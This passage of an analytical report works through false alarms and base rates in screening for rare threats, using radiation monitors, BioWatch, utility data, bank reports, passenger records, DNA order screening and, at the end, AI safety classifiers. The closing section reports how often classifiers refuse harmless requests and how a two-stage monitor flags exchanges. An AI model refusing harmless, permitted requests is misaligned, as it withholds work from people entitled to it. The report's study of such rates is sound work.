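The capacity formula can also give the false-alarm rate that a realistic staff could handle. A hundred analysts on duty could examine 1,200 alarms an hour, or one for every 100,000 packets. Axelsson set the same rate as a target in 2000, and the tool's rate was about 370 times higher.

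The estimate shows only that these research tools were unusable if a person had to examine each alarm separately, and nobody would run a network that way. A single attack or harmless glitch can involve many packets, so software could group related alarms before an analyst sees them. Erbacher accepts that grouping or filtering might remove most false alarms, and that analysts might dismiss many of the rest at a glance, but he complains that researchers rarely test either possibility.

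Companies report far fewer alarms. Erbacher cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month. That is at least 14 an hour, slightly more than one analyst can examine. These companies must already use stricter thresholds than the tools in Erbacher's calculation, or different methods, and the survey does not show how many attacks they miss as a result. Even at these companies, 52% of the alerts were false and 64% repeated other alerts.

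### Why people miss rare targets

Even when an alarm is real, an inspector may fail to recognize the project, because people are worse at recognizing things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The calculations so far do not include this effect, since they assume that an investigation always gives the right answer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. At the 1% level, each person searched 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool. In a second experiment, the miss rate rose from 11% to 25% to 52% as targets became rarer.

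People also gave up sooner when targets were rare. In that case "nothing there" is almost always the right answer, so people gradually learn to stop looking earlier.

Some researchers suspected that people had seen the targets but pressed the wrong key out of habit. In one simple task, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But it persisted in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, so pressing the wrong key can't be the whole explanation.

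The effect has appeared in several other settings:

- **Luggage.** Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which untrained volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did.
- **Breast cancer.** *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a test of radiologists by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together in one session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.
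- **Video surveillance.** People watching several simulated camera feeds missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).
- **A phone game.** Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by people playing at being airport screeners. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

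The breast cancer study is the most relevant of these because it tested experts at their normal work with the same images in both conditions. But the radiologists in the single session knew they were in a study and may have tried harder, so rarity may not explain the whole gap between 30% and 12%.

Mind wandering may also explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four displays, they asked whether the person's mind had wandered. People again missed more of the rare targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for more than half of the difference. They caution that rarity probably also has some direct effect. They measured mind wandering but did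 not control it, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about cause and effect.

Much of the prevalence effect looks like a change of threshold on the ROC curve. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people who search for rare targets usually find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They become stricter without being asked. The opposite can also happen, when clear examples become scarce and people widen their idea of what counts as a target. Inspectors who did that would find more projects but also report more innocent labs.

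In the example of the million labs, inspectors would investigate 20,000 alarms a year, of which about eight, or 0.04%, would be real. Targets were more common than that in almost all of these experiments. If inspectors missed 30% of the real projects among these alarms, as people missed 30% of targets in the 2005 experiment when 1% of the pictures contained one, the overall detection rate would fall from 83% to 58%. This is a rough guess, because a 40-hour investigation with documents and interviews is very different from glancing at a picture. The experiments are a better guide to the quick first look that decides which alarms get a full investigation.

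### Can training reduce the misses?

Attempts to remove the prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It inserted short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had partly become more willing to report a target.

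Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners responded to a similar method. They searched five sets of simulated bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where half of the bags contained one and the screeners learned whether they were right. They detected more threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the fourth set changed both the number of threats and the feedback, the result does not show which change helped.

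An agency could train inspectors by planting mock projects among the real alarms. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested planted targets with feedback and found that they helped most when they matched the target people later had to find. Inspectors who practiced on mock virus labs might therefore get better at finding virus labs but improve little at finding other dangerous projects.

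Inspectors could also choose the most suspicious lab in every batch of 50 instead of deciding whether each one is suspicious. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Choosing one lab per batch would also keep the number of full investigations within budget, although nobody seems to have tried it on anything like a lab inspection.

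### Alarm fatigue

People can also stop taking alarms seriously before they look for a target. This problem, called alarm fatigue, is familiar in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often for no good reason that staff may respond slowly or switch them off. The plant and ship operators in Axelsson's review had mostly lost trust in their alarms by the time half were false. Among the million labs, more than 99.9% of alarms would be false.

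It is hard to say how quickly lab inspectors would reach that point. Much of the evidence comes from people who hear alarms while doing another job, such as running a ship or caring for patients, and they have good reason to ignore a device that keeps interrupting them. An inspector's whole job is to investigate alarms. But plant operators and nurses soon find out when they have ignored a real alarm, while an inspector might never find out.

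At 40 hours per case, the 500 inspectors in the illustration would each handle 40 cases a year. Only about eight of the 20,000 alarms would be real, so the average inspector would receive a real one about once every 60 years. An inspector who closed every case without looking would be right 99.96% of the time and would get through more cases than a careful colleague. A supervisor could not tell the two apart by their results unless some of the cases were planted.

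## How have sensors that screen cargo, city air and household electricity performed?

Governments already run large sensor systems that look for rare threats. Radiation detectors screen traffic at US ports and borders, samplers test the air in US cities, and police have searched household electricity data for hidden cannabis farms. In most of the known false alarms from these systems, the sensor gave a correct reading, but the signal came from something harmless.

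### Random error and harmless look-alikes

Some false alarms are random errors. For example, radiation reaches a detector in irregular bursts, and a burst can push the reading above the threshold when nothing unusual is there. Others come from harmless look-alikes. A truckload of granite tile is slightly radioactive, so a detector that reacts to it is working properly.

Better instruments and longer measurements reduce random error. Averaging four independent readings halves it, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. But better instruments and longer measurements don't prevent false alarms from granite, because even a perfect radiation detector would react to it every time. To tell granite from a smuggled bomb part, inspectors have to measure something else, such as the energy of the radiation, or look inside the truck.

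Signal separation shows how much a more precise instrument could help. The scores of harmless units vary partly because the instrument is imprecise and partly because the units really differ, and the two variances (squared standard deviations) add up. If imprecision accounts for a share *s* of the total variance, removing all of it raises d′ to

d′ / √(1 − *s*)

The table applies this to the earlier example of 20,000 investigations a year and a d′ of 3.

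| Illustration: instrument | d′ | Detected among 1 million units | Detected among 100 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 83% | 29% |
| Perfect, if imprecision was 10% of the variance | 3.2 | 87% | 35% |
| Perfect, if imprecision was 50% of the variance | 4.2 | 99% | 76% |

A perfect instrument would improve results greatly in the last case but only slightly in the case above it. The formula also overstates how well real systems perform, because it assumes that readings from harmless units follow one smooth distribution. Harmless look-alikes often form a separate group with high readings, and they can cause nearly all alarms once the threshold is strict enough to exclude random errors.

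### Radiation monitors at ports and borders

In fiscal year 2003, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began installing radiation portal monitors at seaports and border crossings. These are large fixed detectors that vehicles and containers pass through, meant to stop terrorists from smuggling in material for a nuclear weapon or a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. There were almost 1,400 monitors according to *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. They scan more than 100 million vehicles a year, according to a GAO blog post relayed by the news site Hazmat Nation. That averages about 200 vehicles per monitor per day.

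The older monitors use a plastic that detects radiation but, as GAO explained, cannot distinguish harmless natural sources from dangerous ones. Ceramics, fertilizer and granite tile all set off what DHS calls "nuisance alarms". HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that after an alarm the vehicle goes to a separate inspection area, where an officer looks for the source with a handheld detector.

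Calculating the precision of these alarms would require reliable counts of both alarms and real finds. To illustrate the workload with an invented alarm rate, if one vehicle in 100 set off an alarm and each inspection took 15 minutes, screening 100 million vehicles a year would lead to a million inspections and 250,000 hours of work, enough for about 156 full-time officers. Marine Link, a shipping news site, describes the real workload as a tremendous number of hours.

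DHS at first expected to reduce both false alarms and missed threats by using new monitors called "advanced spectroscopic portals", which identify radioactive materials by the characteristic energies of the radiation they emit. But GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) reported that preliminary tests showed the technology's limits. The new monitors also cost significantly more, and a second GAO report that year noted that Congress wanted proof of a significant improvement before DHS bought the full number.

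By 2016, DHS had settled on a more modest plan. Studies suggested that the existing monitors could last until at least 2030, and new alarm settings let some of them separate natural radiation from threats more reliably. DHS planned to put about 120 of these upgraded monitors on the northern border and buy 150 to 250 better commercial models for busy ports. GAO reported that the aim was to cut nuisance alarms by 99%. In the invented example, that would reduce a million inspections to 10,000, which about two officers could handle.

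Even after a 99% cut in false alarms, nearly all the remaining alarms might still be false, but 10,000 quick inspections are much easier to accept than a million. That target has been hard to reach. At some busy ports, the upgraded monitors still raised too many alarms for officers to do other work in between. In later tests, the newer replacements produced more nuisance alarms than planned, HSToday reported, and GAO expected their delivery to be late.

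Nobody knows how many real threats have passed through the monitors. Officials can measure a monitor's detection rate by driving test sources through it, but they cannot count the smugglers who never set off an alarm. Dense shielding can hide radioactive material, and so can naturally radioactive cargo such as granite. An officer who had seen hundreds of harmless granite alarms might wave through a load with smuggled material packed inside.

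### Did BioWatch raise false alarms?

BioWatch is a DHS program that tests city air for germs that terrorists might release. In 2015 it had collectors in 30 US cities, on rooftops and in places such as subways and airports. Staff removed the filters by hand and had them tested, a process that could take up to 36 hours, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2015). Its 2014 budget was $87 million.

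The tests look for stretches of DNA from particular germs. DHS calls a positive finding a BioWatch Actionable Result, and GAO's *BioWatch Technical Capabilities* tallied these results for each year from 2003 to 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reported 149 mistaken detections in that period. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, counted only a few dozen positive results, possibly because their count covered a shorter period. None of these had turned out to be an attack.

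Most of the mistaken detections were for the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease that can be fatal. The bacterium has close relatives that pose no danger to people. Surveys have found *Francisella novicida* and similar strains widely across the United States, and Infection Control Today reports that they are a likely source of the false positives. They share some of the DNA that the tests detect, so repeating the test on the same filter would probably give the same result.

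DHS denied that these were false positives. According to the National Academies, it argued that the tests had found the DNA they were designed to find. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called all 149 false positives, and GAO's audit also contradicted the DHS position.

DHS judged the alerts by whether the laboratory test had worked, and by that standard the number of false alarms could be close to zero. But city officials needed to know whether someone had attacked their city, and no one ever had. Some of them spent hours in tense discussion before deciding to disregard an alert. This report counts all 149 alerts as false alarms because the purpose of a monitoring system is to tell officials whether there has been an attack.

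BioWatch had a low false-alarm rate by the standards of the earlier tables. The National Academies report that laboratories had analyzed millions of samples, and even if that means only two million, 149 false alarms would be about one per 13,000 samples. Alarm precision was still zero, because there seem to have been no attacks to detect. With no real attacks in 149 alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on long-run precision is about 2%, assuming that the alarms are independent and conditions stay the same.

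The alarms came about once a month across the whole country, few enough to manage, but each one required a difficult decision. Treating an alarm as real could mean giving medicine to many people, while ignoring a real attack could lead to thousands of deaths. At 12 alarms a year, the $87 million budget works out to roughly $7 million per alarm, although that money also paid for all the routine sampling.

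A more specific DNA test would help more than a more sensitive one. Research described in Infection Control Today compared more than 120 *Francisella* genomes and found that only a few contained plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. Plasmids give researchers another way to tell the dangerous strains from their relatives. But the tularemia bacterium also lives in wild animals, so even a perfect test for it would not prove that someone released it deliberately.

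DHS had also wanted an automated "lab in a box" that would cut the time to a result to six hours. It canceled the purchase in April 2014 because it judged the advantages too small to justify the cost, according to the National Academies. Faster results could save lives in a real attack, but if the machine had looked for the same DNA, harmless bacteria would have set it off too.

The share of attacks that BioWatch would miss is also unknown. DHS wanted it to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But 12 years after the launch, officials told GAO that they had never set technical performance requirements to measure the system against that goal, HSToday reported. GAO concluded that DHS had not tested BioWatch enough to support its claims. There have been no known attacks, so BioWatch's record can't show whether it would detect one.

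### Finding cannabis farms through electricity use

The search for cannabis farms in ordinary houses is the closest precedent for finding a secret laboratory in a private building. Cannabis grown indoors needs strong lights, which use a lot of electricity. Growers commonly keep the lights on for 18 hours a day while the plants are young and 12 hours once they mature, so a farm's electricity use may be high and follow a regular daily pattern.

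In about 2014, police in Sacramento, California, arranged to get lists of customers who used a lot of electricity from the local public utility, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD). A log of the requests, filed in court as the *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025), includes one from October 2015 for houses and warehouses in five zip codes that used at least 5,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later helped represent a nonprofit community group, the Asian American Liberation Network, and two residents in a lawsuit against the program. According to EFF, police asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers, and SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips about high use over about a decade.

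The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes a much narrower search. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for customers who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. In October 2023, removing addresses outside the city left 4,800 customers. SMUD then checked these for a 12-hour or 18-hour usage pattern and found four. The next three searches produced nine, six and nine names. According to the City, police officers received only these short lists, not the detailed meter readings.

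Filtering for the daily pattern removed more than 99.9% of the households that had been flagged for total use. It worked much better than raising the threshold on total use might have, because a large air-conditioned house can use as much electricity as a cannabis farm but rarely does so on a strict 12-hour schedule. The filter spared thousands of people a possible police inquiry, but SMUD had to analyze its customers' hourly data to find the pattern, and hourly data can reveal when people sleep or leave home.

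### How many of the tips were real?

The City reports that between 2018 and 2023, police obtained 575 search warrants that began with SMUD data, and that 97% of them, or about 558, led to the seizure of an illegal cannabis crop. The 97% figure comes from an expert report that the City cited in a brief in its own defense. Elsewhere, the same brief gives "nearly 97%" as the share of all cannabis investigations that started with SMUD data, which is a different measure.

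Even if the 97% is right, it applies to warrants, not tips. Police did not normally seek a warrant based on electricity use alone. Customers who used between 2,800 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours usually got a letter giving them 30 days to correct any violation. For heavier users and people the unit had already dealt with, officers looked for other evidence, such as by viewing the house from outside. These steps removed most of the weaker cases before anyone applied for a warrant.

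The share of tips that were correct is much less certain. If all 558 farms were among the 33,000 tips, at least 1.7% of the tips were correct. The true share could be far higher, because the tips also went to other police agencies, which may have found other farms, and some households may have appeared on many lists. The City gives no results for the 28 entries on its four most recent short lists, and it does not dispute that even the filtered lists sometimes included people who grew no cannabis.

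The households on the lists did use a lot of electricity, and the dispute was never about faulty meters, so random error played little part in this. Residents and analysts mentioned air conditioning, heat pumps, heated swimming pools, Christmas lights and cryptocurrency mining as explanations. EFF reports that one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours the previous month, well above the threshold for suspicion.

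Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued, uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In his account, published in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, sheriff's deputies came to his house twice. The first time, one pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. The second time, deputies cited his electricity use, accused him of growing marijuana and threatened to arrest him.

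EFF also says suspicion fell unevenly. It says the city issued nearly $100 million in cannabis fines over two years, more than 85% of them to property owners of Asian descent, that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before passing it on, and that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If true, they also weaken the program's statistics, because farms run by people nobody investigated would not appear among the confirmed cases.

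### What did the electricity searches miss?

No one knows how many farms escaped detection. A grower could avoid it by keeping electricity use below the threshold, varying the lighting schedule or stealing power. The City's brief discusses an earlier California case in which a household diverted electricity, so its bills showed far less than it used. The utility found the discrepancy only when it put a separate meter on a nearby pole.

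According to EFF, the threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The City says that police lowered it because growers were using more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Each reduction put more ordinary households above the threshold, which is probably one reason the pattern filter became so important.

Police averaged about 96 warrants a year from SMUD data between 2018 and 2023, but the four searches from October 2023 to December 2024 produced only 28 names in total. There may have been fewer farms by then, or the remaining growers may have learned to avoid the filter. It's impossible to tell which from the totals.

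A hidden weapons laboratory would be harder to find this way. If the City's figures are right, police found about 93 farms a year among SMUD's 650,000 customers, or one per 7,000. That is 14 times the base rate in the illustration of one million labs, even without counting farms that police missed or that other agencies found. Police also had hundreds of confirmed farms to learn from, and the plants' need for regular light produced a distinctive pattern of electricity use. A small biology lab might use no more electricity than an office, and a room full of AI chips would use a lot but could be mistaken for a cryptocurrency mine.

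### What did the courts allow?

California law lets a public utility give customer data to police for an "ongoing investigation". SMUD's request form already had those words printed on it. The City argued that its searches qualified as a continuous, targeted inquiry into a specific crime, and that if police waited for complaints, they would find farms only after a fire or a robbery.

The court disagreed and held that regular requests for everyone's data, without evidence of a crime, were "not an ongoing investigation", as EFF quotes the ruling. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had broken its duty of confidentiality and ordered it to stop handing over zip-code lists unless there was an ongoing investigation. But the court rejected the claim that the program violated the state constitution's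 ban on unreasonable searches, and it rejected all claims against the City. The ruling therefore depends on the wording of a privacy law, which legislators could change.

Surrey, British Columbia, in Canada, had gone further by using electricity records to choose homes for inspection. Provincial law let the city obtain the addresses of unusually heavy users, and its inspectors, accompanied by police, checked these homes for dangerous wiring. When one couple refused to let the police in, the city cut off their power. In *Arkinstall v. Surrey* (2010), the British Columbia Court of Appeal held that inspecting homes this way without a warrant violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Inspectors could still use high electricity use to identify houses of interest, but it did not by itself allow them to enter if the residents refused.

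## How often are flagged payments, passengers, DNA orders and AI requests real threats?

Banks, border police, DNA companies and AI developers screen records and requests instead of radiation or air. A record usually comes with a name, so someone can often check an alarm in minutes without visiting a site. But these organizations count what they flag more carefully than what they confirm, so for most of their systems the published figures give only rough limits on the share of alarms that are real threats.

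### Banks' suspicious activity reports

US banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and some other businesses must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when a customer's payments look as if they might involve a crime. Software usually flags the payments first, and an employee then decides whether to file a SAR.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even if nothing looks wrong. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, 2.2 million of them from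 banks, savings associations and credit unions. The three-month difference in dates is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two sources probably count SARs differently.

FinCEN's review does not give the share of SARs that help to solve a case. The nearest figures come from five FBI programs that cover financial crime, terrorism, drugs and organized crime, public corruption, and criminal groups designated as terrorist organizations. In fiscal 2025, 20,132 SARs, or about one in 240 of those filed, named people whom these programs were investigating. For international terrorism alone, the figure was 636 SARs, or about one in 7,500, and some of the 279 people they named may be innocent.

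The share of useful reports is almost certainly higher than 0.4%, because 464 agencies can search the database. The FBI also arrested 5,957 people with links to SARs or cash reports, and courts convicted 2,795. Those numbers don't show whether a report started each case or an agent found the report after the case was open.

In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the investigations opened by Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators had a main suspect who appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with a report. Nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started about 10% of the agency's investigations. The reports are much more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones.

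Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times during the year, about 13 searches for every SAR filed. FinCEN also analyzes reports in bulk, as it did with 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling. A SAR that nobody follows up on this year can still provide an address or identify a business partner when the same name comes up later.

Investigators can also start with a name and ask banks about it. In fiscal 2025, they sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and businesses they suspected of money laundering or terrorism. Banks found 64,259 matching accounts or transactions, about nine per suspect. These searches have few false alarms because investigators already have evidence against the suspect before they ask.

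About 1,400 users of the database answered a FinCEN survey, and 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. The answers also concern the database as a whole, so they are weak evidence about a typical report in it.

Cautious banks will file reports in doubtful cases, because a needless report takes some staff time but missing a criminal may lead to a fine. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank and other firms for violating the law that governs these reports.

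The total cost of compliance is harder to establish. *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, but that figure does not isolate the cost of SARs. For illustration, if each SAR took two hours to prepare, 4.8 million would take 9.6 million hours, a year's work for 6,000 full-time employees. The real total would also include the time bank staff spent on alerts they reviewed but did not report.

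### Could the same model find hidden AI data centers?

An informal proposal posted online in 2026 would copy this model to detect preparations for large AI training runs. Analysts would collect public information about shell companies, imports of server equipment, building permits, electricity use, grid connections, job advertisements, water consumption and new buildings in satellite images. They would link this information in one network and look for patterns that suggest a hidden data center. By its own description, the proposal is very raw, so it is best to judge the general idea and not its details.

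Banks know who their customers are, see their payments and are legally required to report suspicions. Monitoring based on public sources has none of these advantages. A system closer to the banking model would require reports from chip sellers, cloud computing companies and electric utilities, which can see what a particular customer buys.

The public signs also have a weakness as evidence, because an ordinary data center needs permits, power, cooling and staff just as a secret one does. Ten such signs could make it nearly certain that a building is a data center while barely changing the odds that its owner is breaking an agreement. The signs would also be far from independent, because one construction project causes all of them.

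A register of declared data centers would make the signs much more useful, because an alarm would then mean that a building looks like a data center but is not on the register. A search for undeclared sites would still have to include buildings that nobody lists as data centers. Among a million business electricity customers, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, many of them probably from factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and checking only those at the same rate would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

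The FBI can also compare its reports with thousands of arrests, but these analysts would have no confirmed violations to learn from. A cluster of 16 chips would probably not show up in satellite images or water records.

The IRS figures suggest that such a database would be more useful for supporting investigations that began with other evidence, which is how SARs are usually used. If an employee reported a secret training run, for example, investigators could quickly look up who owned the building, what equipment the company had imported and how much power it used.

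### Passenger records in Germany and Austria

Airlines in the European Union send governments a passenger name record for each booking, which includes names, travel dates and itineraries. Police computers compare the records with lists of wanted people and objects, and with patterns meant to pick out criminals the police do not yet know about. EU rules require a person to check every automatic match before the authorities act on it.

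Germany has published unusually complete results for its passenger screening system, which the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs. heise online's *BKA* reports the government's answer to a parliamentary question from the Left Party. In 2024, the office processed almost 548 million records covering 153.7 million passengers. Its computers produced 207,409 database matches and 6,831 pattern matches, or 214,240 in total. Staff checked them all and passed 89,982 (42%) to border police, customs and other authorities.

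Those cases led to 1,525 arrests, which is 1.7% of the cases passed on and 0.7% of the automatic matches. Arrest was only one of several possible outcomes:

| Germany, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,525 |
| Inquiries into where someone lives | 2,233 |
| Police observation or covert surveillance | 2,363 |
| Targeted open surveillance | 3,908 |
| Refusals of entry | 397 |
| Matches with searches for objects, results not evaluated | 67,059 |

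Most of the cases that staff passed on apparently concerned objects, presumably including lost or stolen passports, and the government has no record of their outcomes. If all 67,059 object cases were among the 89,982 that staff passed on, about 22,900 cases concerned people, and the police took one of the listed measures in roughly 45% of these. The share of real alarms could be 0.7% or more than 40%, depending on what counts as success.

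The arrests come to about one per 100,000 passengers, the same as the base rate in the illustration of one million labs. If only arrests count as real threats, the false-alarm rate was about 0.14% per passenger. A lab-monitoring system with that false-alarm rate and near-perfect detection would also have a precision of about 0.7%.

It would be hard for a lab-monitoring system to do as well, because 97% of the German matches came from databases of people and objects the authorities were already looking for, and a hidden lab would not be in any such database. The 6,831 pattern matches would be a better guide to how well police can find unknown suspects, but the published figures don't show how many of the arrests came from them.

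The workload was moderate. The police office had 93 positions for this work, and the agency that ran the computers had another 134. If each of the 93 police employees spent all of a 1,600-hour working year checking matches, they would have about 42 minutes for each match.

Austria's early results were much worse. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, from an Austrian digital rights group, gives official figures from February to mid-May 2019, when the system had just started. The system checked 7.63 million records and produced about 490 matches a day for staff to review. Over the whole period, staff confirmed 51 matches, and airport personnel intervened in 30 cases.

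At 490 a day, there would have been between 37,000 and 50,000 matches, depending on when the system started. Staff therefore confirmed about one match in 700 to 1,000, while German staff passed on 42%. A new system with poorly adjusted name matching could explain part of the difference. Austria may also have used a stricter definition of a confirmed match, and the German total includes many objects.

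epicenter.works argues that even better accuracy cannot avoid the problem of searching for a few suspects in a large population. That is too strong, since a lower false-alarm rate raises precision however rare the suspects are. But its complaint about the burden on innocent passengers is reasonable, because a match can lead to questioning or a missed flight even if the police soon realize their mistake.

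Comparable figures for the whole EU are hard to find. EDRi (2020), an association of digital rights groups, criticized the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) and an accompanying document for an "appalling lack of evidence", including a lack of statistics. After a judgment by the EU's highest court, the EDPB (2025), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, gave national passenger units further guidance on limiting their use of the records. Results from 2019 or 2024 may therefore not reflect how the systems will work in future.

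### Orders for synthetic DNA

When a DNA company screens an order, software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous genes. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Companies can also screen every new customer, whatever they order.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The United States does not require all orders to be screened, although recipients of federal research money must buy from companies that screen. Order screening also misses labs that print their own DNA.

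DNA companies don't appear to publish how many orders they flag or how many of those they clear after review. Almost all flagged customers are probably legitimate, because researchers who develop vaccines and tests need sequences from dangerous organisms. But nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or precision without the companies' counts.

The number of DNA orders that companies must review depends heavily on the database they use for screening. Asimov Press, a science publisher, explains that a database containing the whole genomes of regulated pathogens would flag many harmless sequences and still miss toxins from organisms that nobody has studied. Some of a pathogen's genes do ordinary jobs and resemble genes in harmless species, so they can cause false alarms, much as granite can set off a port's radiation monitor. If the database is too broad, companies have too many flagged orders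 to review each one in detail.

The cost of checking a customer is better documented. In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas, Palya and colleagues created 41 customer profiles and paired them with simulated orders for sequences of concern. Human screeners and five AI models checked each customer's employer, email domain, publications and presence on sanctions lists. The human check cost $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes of work at an assumed wage of $54 an hour. The cost fell to $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed its report.

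The best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the human screeners, but that difference is uncertain because there were only 41 profiles. The models more often missed warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, because researchers in China are more likely to use personal accounts.

Even a check by hand costs far less than a lab visit. Suppose companies flagged 1% of one million orders. Checking all 10,000 customers would cost about $140,000 by hand or $12,000 with AI help. Spending 40 hours inspecting each one at the same wage would cost $21.6 million.

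Checking a flagged DNA order takes little effort, partly because the customer wants the DNA. Staff can hold the order until the customer explains what it is for, and refuse to ship it if the explanation is poor. An inspector who suspects a lab of secret work has no such leverage over its owner and may have to find the evidence without help.

Checking a customer's legitimacy costs companies about ten times as much per order as the automated screening of the sequence. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and their customers, and nearly all named uncertainty about what counts as adequate screening as the biggest cost. Hovde and colleagues suggest a shared list of institutions that already have permission to work with dangerous pathogens, so their researchers could skip further checks. That would remove many false alarms but also reduce the chance of catching someone who misused a position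 at one of those institutions.

It is also uncertain how many dangerous orders the screens miss. Researchers have tested them with simulated orders and found gaps, and developers are working on tools that better detect disguised or AI-designed sequences. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes that more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if 80% of companies screened and 90% of those did it well, 28% of companies would still have no effective screen.

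Hovde and colleagues favor mandatory screening and cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. That result depends on assumptions about how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much screening would reduce the risk. But since each check costs so little, a very small reduction in risk could justify many false alarms.

### AI requests about biology and hacking

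AI developers use classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A classifier might allow a chemistry homework question but block instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more figures on false alarms than most competitors.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, described that increase as not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been lower. The newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

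The newer version works in two stages. A test that needs very little computation checks every exchange using the model's internal calculations, and a more accurate classifier then checks the exchanges that the test flags. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts the share flagged by the first test at about 5.5%. The second stage clears about 99% of those exchanges, and most of the users involved never learn that their exchanges were flagged.

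The 0.05% is probably close to the true false-alarm rate. The conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports it as the refusal rate on all production traffic, which would include any real attempts at misuse. The two rates would be almost the same unless a substantial share of the refused requests were malicious.

Nobody has published the number of malicious AI requests, so the share of refusals that are correct is unknown. Suppose one request in a million were a real attempt to build a weapon and the classifier caught every one. If it also refused 0.05% of harmless requests, the likelihood ratio would be 2,000, and about one refusal in 500 would be correct.

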